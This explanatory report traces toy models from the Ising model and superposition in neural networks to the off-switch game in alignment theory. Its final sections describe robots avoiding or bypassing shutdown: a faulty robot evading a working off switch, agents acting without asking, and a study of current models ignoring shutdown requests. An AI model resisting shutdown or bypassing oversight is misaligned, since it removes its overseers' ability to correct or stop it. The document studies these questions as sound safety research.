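# Toy models as a research heuristic in AI safety

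## What a toy model is: the example of the Ising model

A toy model is a highly simplified system that researchers study because it still shows the phenomenon they care about. The real system they hope to learn about is the target system. A result transfers when it also holds in the target system for the same reason. Physicists have worked this way for about a century, and the approach is now common in AI safety, where the target systems are too large and complex for anyone to understand fully. Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016), in *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, characterise toy models as strongly idealised, extremely simple and directed at some phenomenon in the world. They draw no sharp boundary between toy models and other models, since simplicity and idealisation come in degrees.

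This report uses several terms from AI. A neural network is a program made of many small numerical units, and its activations are the numbers those units produce for a given input. Training adjusts the connections between units until the outputs fit a set of examples or earn a high score. A language model is a large network trained to predict text. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on narrower data. Interpretability is the study of what a network's internals represent and compute. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend them to.

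### Spins on a chain and on a square lattice

A magnet loses its magnetism above a certain temperature, called the Curie temperature. In the early 1920s, physicists could not explain how atoms that influence only their close neighbours line up across a whole piece of metal. Wilhelm Lenz proposed a model in 1920 and passed it to a doctoral student, Ernst Ising (de Oliveira, 2025, *Origins of the Ising model*).

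Each atom becomes a "spin" s with only two possible values, +1 (up) and −1 (down). The spins sit on a regular lattice and only neighbours interact. The energy is

E = −J × (sum of sᵢsⱼ over neighbouring pairs),

where J is a positive number, the strength of the interaction. A pair that agrees contributes −J and a pair that disagrees contributes +J, so the energy is lowest when all spins point the same way. Heat works against this. At temperature T, an arrangement with energy E occurs with probability proportional to e^(−E/kT), where k is Boltzmann's constant. De Oliveira counts this probability rule as part of the model's definition, along with the energy. Almost everything else about a real magnet is gone.

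Whether the model magnetises turns out to depend on its dimension. Take a chain of N spins, all up, and flip every spin to the right of some point. Exactly one neighbouring pair now disagrees, and its energy has risen from −J to +J. This boundary, a domain wall, costs 2J however long the chain is. But the wall can sit in any of N − 1 places, which gives it an entropy of k ln(N − 1). At a fixed temperature a system settles where its free energy (energy minus temperature times entropy) is lowest, and one wall changes the free energy by

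ΔF = 2J − kT ln(N − 1).

At any temperature above absolute zero, this is negative for a long enough chain, so walls appear and break the chain into up and down stretches that cancel out. At kT = J/5 there is only about one wall per 22,000 spins, but a row of atoms one centimetre long contains tens of millions. In Ising's exact solution, the magnetisation of the chain with no external field is likewise zero at every temperature above absolute zero.

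On a square lattice a wall has to close into a loop around an island of flipped spins. A loop of length L separates L pairs, so it costs 2JL. Its entropy grows with L too, because at each step the wall can go straight on, left or right, which allows at most roughly 3^L shapes. So

ΔF ≈ L × (2J − kT ln 3).

Whether long walls form now depends on temperature, not just on their length. Below kT/J = 2/ln 3, about 1.82, long walls add more energy than their entropy can offset, so only small islands survive and the majority direction holds. This estimate of the critical temperature is too low because the count includes paths that cross themselves or never close. The exact value is kT/J = 2/ln(1+√2), about 2.269. Hendrik Kramers and Gregory Wannier located it in 1941, and Lars Onsager published the full solution of the square lattice without an external field in 1944.

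Ising had none of this, and reached the wrong conclusion about three dimensions. In *Contribution to the Theory of Ferromagnetism*, Ising (1925) imagined a crystal built from parallel chains and argued that differences between the chains would take too much energy, so all of them had to carry the same pattern. Such a bundle is equivalent to one chain with stronger magnets, and it fails to magnetise for the same reason. The paper's abstract says that the negative result "also extends to the three-dimensional model". The doctoral thesis behind the paper was more careful. *The Fate of Ernst Ising and the Fate of his Model* (Ising, Folk and colleagues, 2017), a history whose first author is Ising's son, quotes Ising as allowing that a spatial model might have the stability the chain lacks, but expecting that it would not.

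Others soon doubted the three-dimensional claim. According to de Oliveira, Karl Herzfeld remarked in 1925 that it still needed a proof, and Wolfgang Pauli said at a 1930 conference that a three-dimensional version would very likely magnetise. In 1936 Rudolf Peierls proved that the square lattice magnetises at low temperature, using an argument about the walls between regions of opposite spin. His result extends to three dimensions, because a cubic lattice is a stack of square ones and the bonds between layers only strengthen the magnetisation.

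Ising's proof about the chain was correct, but the chain is too simple to show a phase transition because it has no walls whose energy grows with their length. Pierre Weiss's older theory errs the other way. It replaces a spin's neighbours with an average over the whole magnet, and so predicts a phase transition in every dimension, including on the chain, where there is none. For the square lattice, it gives a critical temperature of kT/J = 4.

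### Why a fluid behaves like a magnet

Ising and colleagues report that in the late 1940s and the 1950s physicists thought the model described magnetic materials poorly. Real spins can point in any direction, and real forces extend beyond the nearest neighbour. The model succeeded more narrowly, in describing how materials behave very close to their critical temperature T_c.

Just below T_c, the magnetisation shrinks in proportion to (T_c − T)^β, where β is called a critical exponent. Weiss's theory gives β = 1/2 in every dimension, while the Ising model gives exactly 1/8 on the square lattice. For three dimensions, *Easy bootstrap for the 3D Ising model* (2023) lists precise values of two related exponents, which give a β of about 0.326.

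Liquid and vapour have different densities, and as a fluid approaches its critical point the difference vanishes, again as a power of the distance from T_c. *Improved high-temperature expansion and critical equation of state of three-dimensional Ising-like systems* lists a measurement of that power as 0.324, with an uncertainty of 0.002. A model of magnetism with two-valued spins thus predicts how a boiling fluid loses the distinction between liquid and gas. The agreement is slightly less close than that measurement suggests, since another in the same table gives 0.341 with the same stated uncertainty, but both values are far from 1/2.

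Physicists call this universality, and they can explain it. Batterman (2017), in *Universality and RG Explanations*, describes a procedure devised by the physicist Leo Kadanoff. Near the critical point, droplets of up spins contain droplets of down spins, which contain smaller droplets of up spins, down to the scale of single atoms. The procedure divides the lattice into blocks of nine spins and replaces each block with one spin that points the way the majority did. It then shrinks the new lattice to the old spacing, adjusts the interaction strength to match, and repeats. Each round removes small-scale detail. Systems that began very differently end up at the same description, a fixed point that further rounds leave unchanged, and the behaviour of the procedure near that point determines the exponents. The number of dimensions and the symmetry of the ordered state still matter at the end,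 and Ising and colleagues add the range of the forces. Whether the forces are magnetic or electric makes no difference.

The Ising model can describe a fluid if up means "a molecule is here" and down means "empty". The fit is imperfect because liquid and vapour are not exact mirror images of each other, as up and down are in a magnet. *Critical Phenomena and Renormalization-Group Theory* nevertheless places fluids in the Ising class, along with mixtures of two fluids and magnets with a single preferred axis, and treats the missing symmetry as a source of corrections to the leading behaviour.

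So physicists can state in advance which results should transfer. Exponents should, but critical temperatures should not, and they do differ between substances, with water's at 647 K and carbon dioxide's at 304 K. The theory also predicts that a change of dimension must change the exponent, and experimenters have checked this. Ising and colleagues describe measurements on a single atomic layer of iron, which is about as close to two dimensions as a magnet can get. The measured exponent was 0.13 ± 0.02, against a predicted 0.125.

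### What philosophers disagree about

Philosophers of science have argued over why such a crude model explains anything. Batterman and Rice (2014) argue in *Minimal Model Explanations* that the explanation lies in an account of why the details separating the model from real systems are irrelevant, rather than in the features they share. Marc Lange objected that the model shares dimension and symmetry with a fluid, and explains because it represents the fluid accurately enough in those respects. Batterman grants the shared features but asks why those are the ones that matter. That seems the right question, at least for anyone choosing a toy model in a new field, because it is easy to list what two systems have in common but hard to know which of those features produce the behaviour. For the Ising model, the block procedure shows which ones do.

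Reutlinger and colleagues call a model "embedded" when it belongs to a well-confirmed theory. Their simplest example is a model of a single planet circling the Sun. The model is false because other planets exist, but an astronomer can use Newtonian mechanics to add them and to explain why leaving them out does little harm. Reutlinger and colleagues also class the Ising model as embedded. An embedded model can provide a how-actually explanation, an account of the mechanism that actually produces the phenomenon in the target system, if the theory can justify the model's simplifications.

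Other toy models stand alone. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, two kinds of agents live on a grid, and each moves if fewer than about 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind. Segregated blocks soon form, although no agent wants to live in a segregated city. There is no confirmed theory of cities to show whether the model can safely leave out income or housing policy. So on their view, Schelling's model gives a how-possibly explanation, which describes a mechanism that could produce segregation without showing that it does so in Chicago or anywhere else. They still think the model is useful, because it refutes the claim that segregation *must* come from strong prejudice and can serve as a first draft for a better model or as a teaching aid.

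Toy models of neural networks probably belong with Schelling's. Researchers have no theory of trained networks, comparable to Newtonian mechanics, that would let them add back what a toy model leaves out.

Luczak (2017), in *Talk about toy models*, argues that a toy model need not represent anything. The example is the Kac ring, a circle of black and white balls that all move one place at a time and change colour when they cross marked points. Physicists use it to think about how a system can appear to settle into equilibrium under reversible rules, and nobody takes it to represent a gas. Nguyen (2019), in *It's not a game*, argues nearly the opposite, that toy models can represent their targets accurately if we interpret them properly and don't require them to resemble those targets. They sacrifice precision for generality. On this interpretation, Schelling's grid means only that mild preferences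 make a city susceptible to segregation, which may well be true of Chicago.

Nguyen's claim about accuracy may also be irrelevant. A city can be susceptible to segregation through mild preferences but actually be segregated because of discrimination in housing. So even if Nguyen is right, moving from a how-possibly explanation to a how-actually explanation still requires evidence from the target system.

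### From the toy to the real network, one change at a time

In the February 2026 post *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?*, Ziming Liu, who trained as a physicist, warns against applying the physics notion of a toy model to AI unchanged. In physics, nature provides the data, but an AI researcher can choose both the data and the network, and can simplify either one without the other. This gives four regimes, and Liu counts all of them as toy models except the one in which neither is simplified.

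| | Simple data | Complex data |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple network** | Zone 1: much of machine-learning theory, where proofs need strong assumptions | Zone 3: a simple model fitted to complicated observations, as in traditional science |
| **Complex network** | Zone 2: real language models on small, controlled tasks | Zone 4: mainstream AI |

Zone 1 includes a small network trained on artificial data to show superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Zone 3 works more like a hypothesis test. If a network with a certain built-in symmetry fits the data well, the data probably have that symmetry.

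Liu states the usual objection to toy models, that a result may fail in the real system or may hold there "for entirely different reasons". Liu proposes interpolating between the two systems by changing one feature at a time and watching for where the behaviour changes. If a researcher fully understands the toy model and the real system behaves differently, the behaviour must change somewhere along the path, sharply or gradually, and the researcher should study that change.

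One of Liu's examples concerns a diffusion model, a type of image generator, which behaved oddly when trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. A student reproduced the effect with a small network and points in a plane, but it was unclear whether the mechanism was the same, and the quantity the student measured in the toy did not carry over to the original model. The student had changed both the network and the data, so Liu advised keeping the large network and cutting the data to one picture per class, ten in all. A researcher can start from either the simple case or the real one. In another project, a student tried and failed to make simple data complicated enough to show the effect under study, until it turned out that the real data could be made simpler by adjusting a setting.

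In physics, Kadanoff imagined a version of this in which a parameter goes from 0 to 1 and gradually turns one magnet into another, for example by strengthening the forces between second-nearest neighbours. As Batterman explains, the critical exponents stay the same along that path. They change on the path from the Ising model to the Heisenberg model, whose spins can point in any direction, because the symmetry changes. Physicists can work out beforehand whether a path will change the exponents, but a researcher with a neural network has to run the steps to see what changes.

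The choice of what to measure also matters. Suppose Ising had interpolated from the chain to the square lattice by adding one chain at a time. A strip of any finite width has no phase transition above absolute zero, because a wall between regions of opposite spin, running straight across the strip, takes only a finite amount of energy and can form in endlessly many places. Someone who checked only for the transition would have found none at two, ten or a thousand chains, and might have drawn Ising's conclusion more confidently than he did. The warning sign was the typical distance between walls, which at low temperature multiplies with every chain added.

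## Superposition in a small neural network, and in language models

Interpretability researchers would like each neuron in a network to respond to one feature. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in the space of its activations. InceptionV1, an image classifier that many early studies examined, has neurons that respond to curves and little else, but it also has one that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is called polysemantic. In language models, neurons that respond to only one feature long seemed rare. This matters for safety because a researcher with a full list of a model's features could check, for example, that none of those connected with deception play a part in some behaviour. Nobody can make that list by going through the neurons if the neurons are polysemantic.

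Superposition is one possible explanation. A space of m dimensions has only m directions at right angles to one another, but when m is large it has far more that are almost at right angles. A network could give each feature one of these directions and so store more features than it has dimensions. The features would then interfere with one another, since an active feature makes others look slightly active too. If most features are absent most of the time, they are seldom active together and interfere little.

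Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a very small network to find out whether training would ever produce this. Its input x is a list of n numbers, each standing for one feature. A feature is usually zero and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into m numbers and then tries to restore it:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

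W is a table of weights whose columns are the directions that represent the features, b is a list of adjustable constants (biases), and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Training minimises the sum of the squared errors (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², each weighted by its feature's importance Iᵢ.

In one experiment the network had 20 features and 5 dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. A version without the ReLU represented the five most important features and ignored the rest. The version with the ReLU did the same when every feature was always active. As the features became active less often, it began to represent extra ones, starting with the less important.

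The experimenters wrote the list of features themselves, so they could check how the network represented them. The length of a column of W shows whether the network stores that feature, and the angles between columns show which features interfere. Nobody has such a list for a real language model, so nobody can mark a proposed decomposition right or wrong.

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case, which can be worked out by hand, has two features of importance 1 that must share a single dimension, each active with probability p. The following calculation compares only two natural arrangements.

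The network can drop the second feature. With W = [1, 0] it reproduces the first one perfectly, and its best guess for the second is the average value, p/2. The expected error is the variance of the second feature,

p/3 − p²/4.

Or it can store both, with W = [1, −1] and no bias. Then h = x₁ − x₂, and the two outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If only the first feature is active, the outputs are x₁ and 0, which is correct. Errors arise only when both are active, which happens with probability p². Each output is then off by the smaller of the two values, and the square of that averages 1/6, so the expected error is

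p² × 2 × 1/6 = p²/3.

Storing both is better whenever p is below 4/7.

| Probability p that a feature is active | Error if the network drops one | Error if it stores both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 4/7 | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.003 |
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

The ReLU is essential here. Without it, an input with only x₁ active would produce −x₁ in the second output, and storing both features would give a loss of 2p/3, which is higher than the loss from dropping one at any p.

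If the second feature has importance I, between 0 and 1, then by the same reasoning the crossing point is p = 4I/(2 + 5I). For a feature a tenth as important as its partner, this is 0.16, so the network should drop a minor feature unless it is fairly rare.

Elhage and colleagues drew a phase diagram for this case. They varied the importance of the second feature from 0.1 to 10 and the probability that a feature is active from 1 down to 0.01, and trained ten networks at each point. The diagram has three regions. In one, the network ignores the second feature; in another, it stores both in superposition; and in the third, it gives the second feature the whole dimension and drops the first. Comparing formulas like the one above gives the same three regions, with sudden changes between them. The paper calls these phase changes, using the term more loosely than physicists do, since nothing here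 depends on a system growing infinitely large.

The formulas omit an arrangement in which both weights are near 1/√2 and the network records only the sum of the two features. Tom McGrath of DeepMind found it by solving the two-feature case exactly, without biases, in a comment that Elhage and colleagues published with the paper. It appears when both features are common and important. McGrath also found that the best weights can change smoothly from ignoring a feature to storing both, whereas in the simple comparison they jump. Researchers at Redwood Research replicated the phase diagrams and reported that the diagrams look quite different with other functions in place of the ReLU. So the general result, that rare features favour superposition, seems more reliable than any particular boundary in the diagrams.

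### What the paper expected to carry over

With more features, the network arranges them in regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and measured what fraction of a dimension each feature received. The fractions clustered around values that matched particular shapes. Many features formed antipodal pairs, which point in opposite directions, with half a dimension each. Others formed triangles (three features in two dimensions, so 2/3 each), pentagons (2/5) or tetrahedra (3/4). During training, the error fell suddenly when features jumped from one fraction to another.

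The hidden numbers in this model are not really neurons, because rotating the whole arrangement gives a network that behaves identically, so no single axis means anything. To study neurons, the paper added a ReLU to the hidden layer, which makes the individual axes matter, and in one version asked the network to compute the absolute value of 100 features with 40 neurons. When features were common, each neuron served one feature. When they were rarer, some neurons still served one feature while others were polysemantic, serving several. Many neurons had a large weight for one main feature and small weights for others. Earlier work on language models had described similar neurons, which look interpretable at their strongest activations and muddled at weaker ones.

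Elhage and colleagues thought that superposition, and the mixture of clean and polysemantic neurons, would probably appear in real networks. They were much less certain about the learning dynamics and the geometry, which they suspected was at least partly a quirk of the toy model. The best validation they could offer was that the model's predictions fitted what researchers had seen of polysemantic neurons.

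### Searching for the stored features

If a language model stores features in superposition, researchers have to find the features' directions without knowing them in advance. The usual tool has been the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activations of the first. It turns each set of activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, and rebuilds the original from that list. Each entry in the list is a candidate feature. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tried the method on artificial data with planted features before they applied it to real networks, so they could check the features it recovered against the ones they had planted.

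In 2023, Anthropic's interpretability team used a sparse autoencoder to split a layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer language model into more than 4,000 features, most of them far easier to describe than the neurons. In 2024 the company extracted up to 34 million features from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Some responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, and researchers could change the model's behaviour by strengthening or weakening them.

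At the time this looked like strong evidence for superposition, but the method had problems. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, pointed out that the autoencoders lost a lot of information. Replacing a model's activations at one layer with an autoencoder's reconstruction of them typically left the model predicting text only about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Autoencoders trained on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, can also score well on common measures of quality. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it was giving sparse autoencoders lower priority, after simpler probes did better at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Anthropic's team now puts less weight on decomposing models completely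 and more on safety work that can produce results within 6 to 18 months.

None of this refutes superposition. An autoencoder can fail because the features don't exist, because they are not sparse or not directions, or because autoencoders are a poor way to find them. But the successes are also weaker evidence than they seem, since a method that finds tidy features in an untrained network will find some almost anywhere.

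### A prediction with a number in it

Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore tested the toy model differently in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025). (Ziming Liu also wrote the post on kinds of toy model discussed earlier.) They studied scaling laws, the regular way a language model's loss, or prediction error, falls as the model grows.

They took the network of Elhage and colleagues and controlled the amount of superposition with weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero or, if reversed, makes them grow. With little superposition, the loss comes mainly from the features the network drops, so how it falls with size depends on how common those features are. With strong superposition, the network stores nearly all the features and the loss comes from interference between them. Two random directions in m dimensions have a squared overlap of 1/m on average, and when there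 are many more features than dimensions, even the best arrangement can hardly improve on that. So this part of the loss should fall roughly as 1/m, halving when the model's width doubles, almost regardless of the data.

Liu, Liu and Gore then examined several families of open language models. They treated tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads and writes) as features and found that their vectors overlapped about as much as strong superposition implies. After they subtracted the part of the loss that does not depend on width, the rest fell as m to the power −0.91 ± 0.04.

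That is close to the predicted −1. Models that differ in width usually also differ in depth and other respects, and another theory might give a similar exponent. Still, this is probably the best case of transfer from the superposition model so far. One reason to expect this transfer is that the 1/m comes from the geometry of crowded vectors and depends on little else about the network. In this respect the exponent is a little like a critical exponent in physics, although nobody has a theory of which changes to a language model would leave the exponent unchanged.

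The output layer also makes some superposition hard to avoid. The smallest version of GPT-2 chooses among 50,257 tokens using a vector of 768 numbers. If each token counts as a feature, there are about 65 features per dimension.

### Cleaner neurons than expected

In 2026 several groups re-examined neurons and found them to be much better units of analysis than the field had assumed. They looked mainly at the MLP blocks, the parts of a language model that contain its neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced which components a model relies on to produce a given output. They found that explanations based on MLP neurons were as sparse as those based on sparse autoencoder features, without training a second network.

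Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, arguing that superposition had been the wrong explanation for the polysemantic neurons of InceptionV1. Cammarata had helped find the circuit that introduced the idea, in which a car feature seemed to be spread across a set of unrelated dog neurons so that later layers could read it. Cammarata re-examined the circuit and found that nothing reads that combination. When Cammarata retrained the network with ordinary improvements to its architecture, and no change in size or data, the share of neurons in its last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%.

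For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main function, and another 7% have two related ones. The estimate comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata says it depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one function. Many neurons that seem to mix unrelated functions acquired them through a series of related steps. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

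The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has firmer measurements from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many blocks of neurons. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those blocks raised the loss by only 2.9%. Given a short description of a neuron, a second model could distinguish passages where it fired from random text with 95% accuracy. Most neurons had one dominant role, though some were polysemantic.

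Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, asked both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model fires for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. By the usual definition it is polysemantic, but in both cases it adds the name "John". In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

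A model can be hard to understand even if every neuron has a clear job, because explaining a single token can involve many neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated Goodfire's sparsity test on 23 open models, with the same 2.9% limit on the rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model has to keep for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The test measures sparsity, so it neither confirms nor refutes Cammarata's 90% estimate.

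### Whether this contradicts the toy model

Whether a discovery about neurons can contradict a toy model depends on the model. The simplest network of Elhage and colleagues has no neurons in its hidden layer, so such a discovery can't contradict it. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* also emphasises that superposition is different from having polysemantic neurons. For example, if two features each align with one of two neurons, and the feature directions are then rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features. There is still no superposition, because there are only as many features as dimensions.

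Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests that language models have superposition in the residual stream but not among the MLP neurons. The residual stream is a shared list of numbers that carries information between the layers of a transformer, the standard design for language models. The transformer's MLP blocks read from and write to this list. Linsefors argues that the need for compression is much greater in the stream, and that interference everywhere would create too much noise. The sizes make this plausible, since the smallest GPT-2 has 36,864 MLP neurons across its 12 layers, all writing into the same 768 numbers. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes a similar imbalance in the one-layer model from 2023, with features in superposition in the MLP output and more densely in the residual stream.

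If that is right, the 2026 findings weaken the paper's account of neurons but not its basic result. In the versions of the toy with neurons, some neurons could be clean, but only when features were common enough. Elhage and colleagues thought that many features in language models were extremely rare, some appearing in fewer than one token in a million, and the toy's neurons are most mixed when features are that rare. Yet neurons in language models seem to be mostly clean. The toy's agreement with polysemantic neurons, which the paper had offered as its best validation, now looks much weaker. Superposition is still a how-possibly explanation of those neurons, but there is less evidence that it is the how-actually explanation.

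One reason may be that every feature in the main experiments was independent of every other, so any features that shared a neuron were unrelated by construction. Real features come in related groups. Cammarata reports that when InceptionV1 has less room, its neurons cover broader concepts, with one neuron for many kinds of car, and don't combine unrelated ones. The toy model did something similar when Elhage and colleagues gave it pairs of features that always occurred together and too little room for both. It stored a single direction for their sum. Researchers could have asked in 2022 which of the two kinds of data was closer to language, but most later work started from the independent case.

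### Casper's objection to toy tasks

Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, criticised this style of research in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, a 2023 series of posts. He argued that interpretability researchers kept working on tasks so simple that a person could guess the mechanism. In a large model, the hard part is coming up with the right hypothesis, and a toy task removes that difficulty. Success on such tasks therefore gives little reason to expect useful tools for real systems.

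The best reply is that a toy model with known features allows a test that a real system doesn't. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge planted features in artificial data, so they could check whether their autoencoder found them. A method that fails this test is hardly worth trying on a language model. The scaling result also partly answers Casper, because the toy model yielded a far from obvious hypothesis about large models and a number to check.

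But the reply is weaker when a method passes such a test. An autoencoder that recovers planted features has been shown to work only when features are sparse directions, because the experimenter made them that way. A language model's features may or may not be sparse directions, and for several years many researchers built tools assuming they were before anyone had rechecked the neurons with better methods.

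## The off-switch game: a toy model in alignment theory

Interpretability researchers could check whether neurons in real language models behaved as the toy model suggested. Alignment theorists often can't do this, because the systems that worry them, such as an AI capable enough to stop people from switching it off, may not exist yet. So they define a small game or artificial world with exact rules and derive what follows.

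The best-known toy model in alignment theory addresses the old worry that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to keep running, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked what would give a machine a reason to leave its off switch alone.

### Acting, stopping or asking

The game has a robot, a human and one possible action. The human knows what the action is worth to her, but the robot has only a probability for each possible value. The robot's goal is to get the best outcome for the human. It moves first and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer by announcing the action and waiting for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

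Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the human always judges correctly, deferring yields +10 in the good cases and 0 in the bad ones, so it is worth 6.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when the human is rational, deferring is never worse than the robot's best alternative. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. This is true even if the robot is almost sure the action is good, although the advantage is then very small.

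The proof depends on a link between the human's choice and the value of the action. If a coin toss decided whether the robot could proceed, deferring would be worth only 1, and no biased coin would make it better than the best of the other two options. Real people fall somewhere between the coin and the perfect judge. If the human errs with probability q, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth

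0.6 × (1 − q) × 10 − 0.4 × q × 10 = 6 − 10q,

which beats acting only when q is below 0.4. That is also the probability that the robot is wrong if it acts. When gains and losses are equal in size, a robot that leans towards acting should defer only if the human is wrong less often than it is. A robot that is 99% sure should defer only to someone who errs less than 1% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which had better not offer its passenger an off switch.

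They also study a human who errs mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about the action's value is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring is

Δ = σ² × S − |μ| × C,

where C is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess, and S measures how strongly the human's approval depends on the action's value. More uncertainty therefore favours deferring, as long as the human's approval tracks the value at all. *The Off-Switch Game* also warns designers against adding uncertainty for its own sake, since a robot that knows too little about what people want is of little use to them. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

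The guarantee for a rational human rests on several assumptions. The robot must want what is good for the human, and its beliefs must not rule out the truth. The human must know everything relevant that the robot knows. Asking the human must not reduce the payoff, and the game must last a single round. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves point out another assumption, that the human is the robot's only source of information. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide alone.

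### A robot that is wrong about what people want

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) changes the assumption about the robot's beliefs. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the family of models that includes the off-switch game, a robot learns what a human wants from the human's behaviour. The robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Only the human knows θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. But one robot in ten has a sign error in its code and calculates 2 + 52θ instead.

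The faulty robot is uncertain about θ and can learn its value from the human's orders, but it takes the risky action whatever she orders. It scores that action at 2 or 54, depending on θ, and both are better than the safe action or shutting down. In 5% of games the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and the loss of 50 lowers the average result by 2.5. Nobody can win more than 2 in this game, so the human loses on average whatever she does. In the earlier example, a similar bug might make the robot score both outcomes as +10, and then the slightest chance of human error would make deferring look worse than acting.

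Carey then considers a robot hard-coded to obey a shutdown order. The human can now order the safe action and shut down any robot that takes the risky one, for an average of 0.9. But the faulty robot will avoid the state in which the button works if it can. Carey concludes that engineers need a small shutdown module that they can verify separately from the rest of the system. This seems right, since people need an off switch most when something else in the system has already gone wrong, and the theorem doesn't cover robots with important faults.

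A robot can also refuse to defer without having a bug. In an example from *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025), an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book Alice a hotel. Rob's estimate of the booking's value to her is uniformly distributed between −10 and 90. Booking is worth 40 on average, and deferring to a perfectly reliable answer is worth 40.5. If Alice's answer is misleading with probability ε, because of a bad connection or because she is fooling herself, deferring is worth 40.5 − 41ε, and Rob should book without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2%.

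Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared their result to a theorem that free information never makes a decision worse on average. Neth points out that deferring differs from getting information, because Rob must then do what Alice decides. Hearing her decision would never hurt Rob if Rob could ignore it, but then Alice would not have an off switch. Neth also argues that when signals can be misleading, whether Rob defers depends on Rob's prior beliefs about human preferences. The game was appealing because designers wouldn't have to get such details right.

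### What the robot knows and the human doesn't

In Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, the human is rational and the robot has the right goal, but each knows something that the other doesn't. A human wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the robot knows whether its code is legacy or modern. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

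| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always asks, a human with version 1.0 refuses because the average of +3 and −5 is negative, while a human with version 2.0 agrees. The average result is 1. The pair does better if the robot runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. A human with version 1.0 still refuses whenever the robot asks, but she then blocks only the crash, which has a value of −5, and the average rises to 7/4.

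Giving the human more knowledge can make the robot defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the best robot always asks when the human can see only the first digit of her version number. When she can see the whole number, it asks about one type of code and runs the other without permission. Garber and colleagues also prove that a robot can always defer if it can tell the human everything it has observed. In the file game, one message naming the type of code is enough, and the average result rises to 2. A robot that can share only part of what it knows may ask less.

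These robots bypass the off switch because doing so gives the human a better result, so the example does not by itself describe a dangerous machine. Garber and colleagues reply that a model's payoffs may leave out things people care about, in which case a robot that avoids shutdown to maximise those payoffs is a concern.

How the human interprets a question also matters. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot whose sensors show that a shelf bracket is about to give way. Its planned grasp is worth −840 to the operator if the bracket is broken and +430 if it is sound. The operator puts the chance of a broken bracket at 30%, so she expects a gain of 49 and would approve the grasp if asked. Asking carries a penalty and wouldn't change her decision, so the robot goes ahead without asking, and the stack topples. If she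 understood the question itself as a warning, she would stop the robot when asked.

### Shutdown requests to real models

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted shutdown requests into records of unfinished tasks and tested how seven current models responded. When the models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request was genuine, they failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% in recorded sessions with developers. In separate runs on the command-line tasks without this check, non-compliance rose from 0% to 23% for Fable 5 and from 11.7% to 47.5% for Qwen 3.8 27B.

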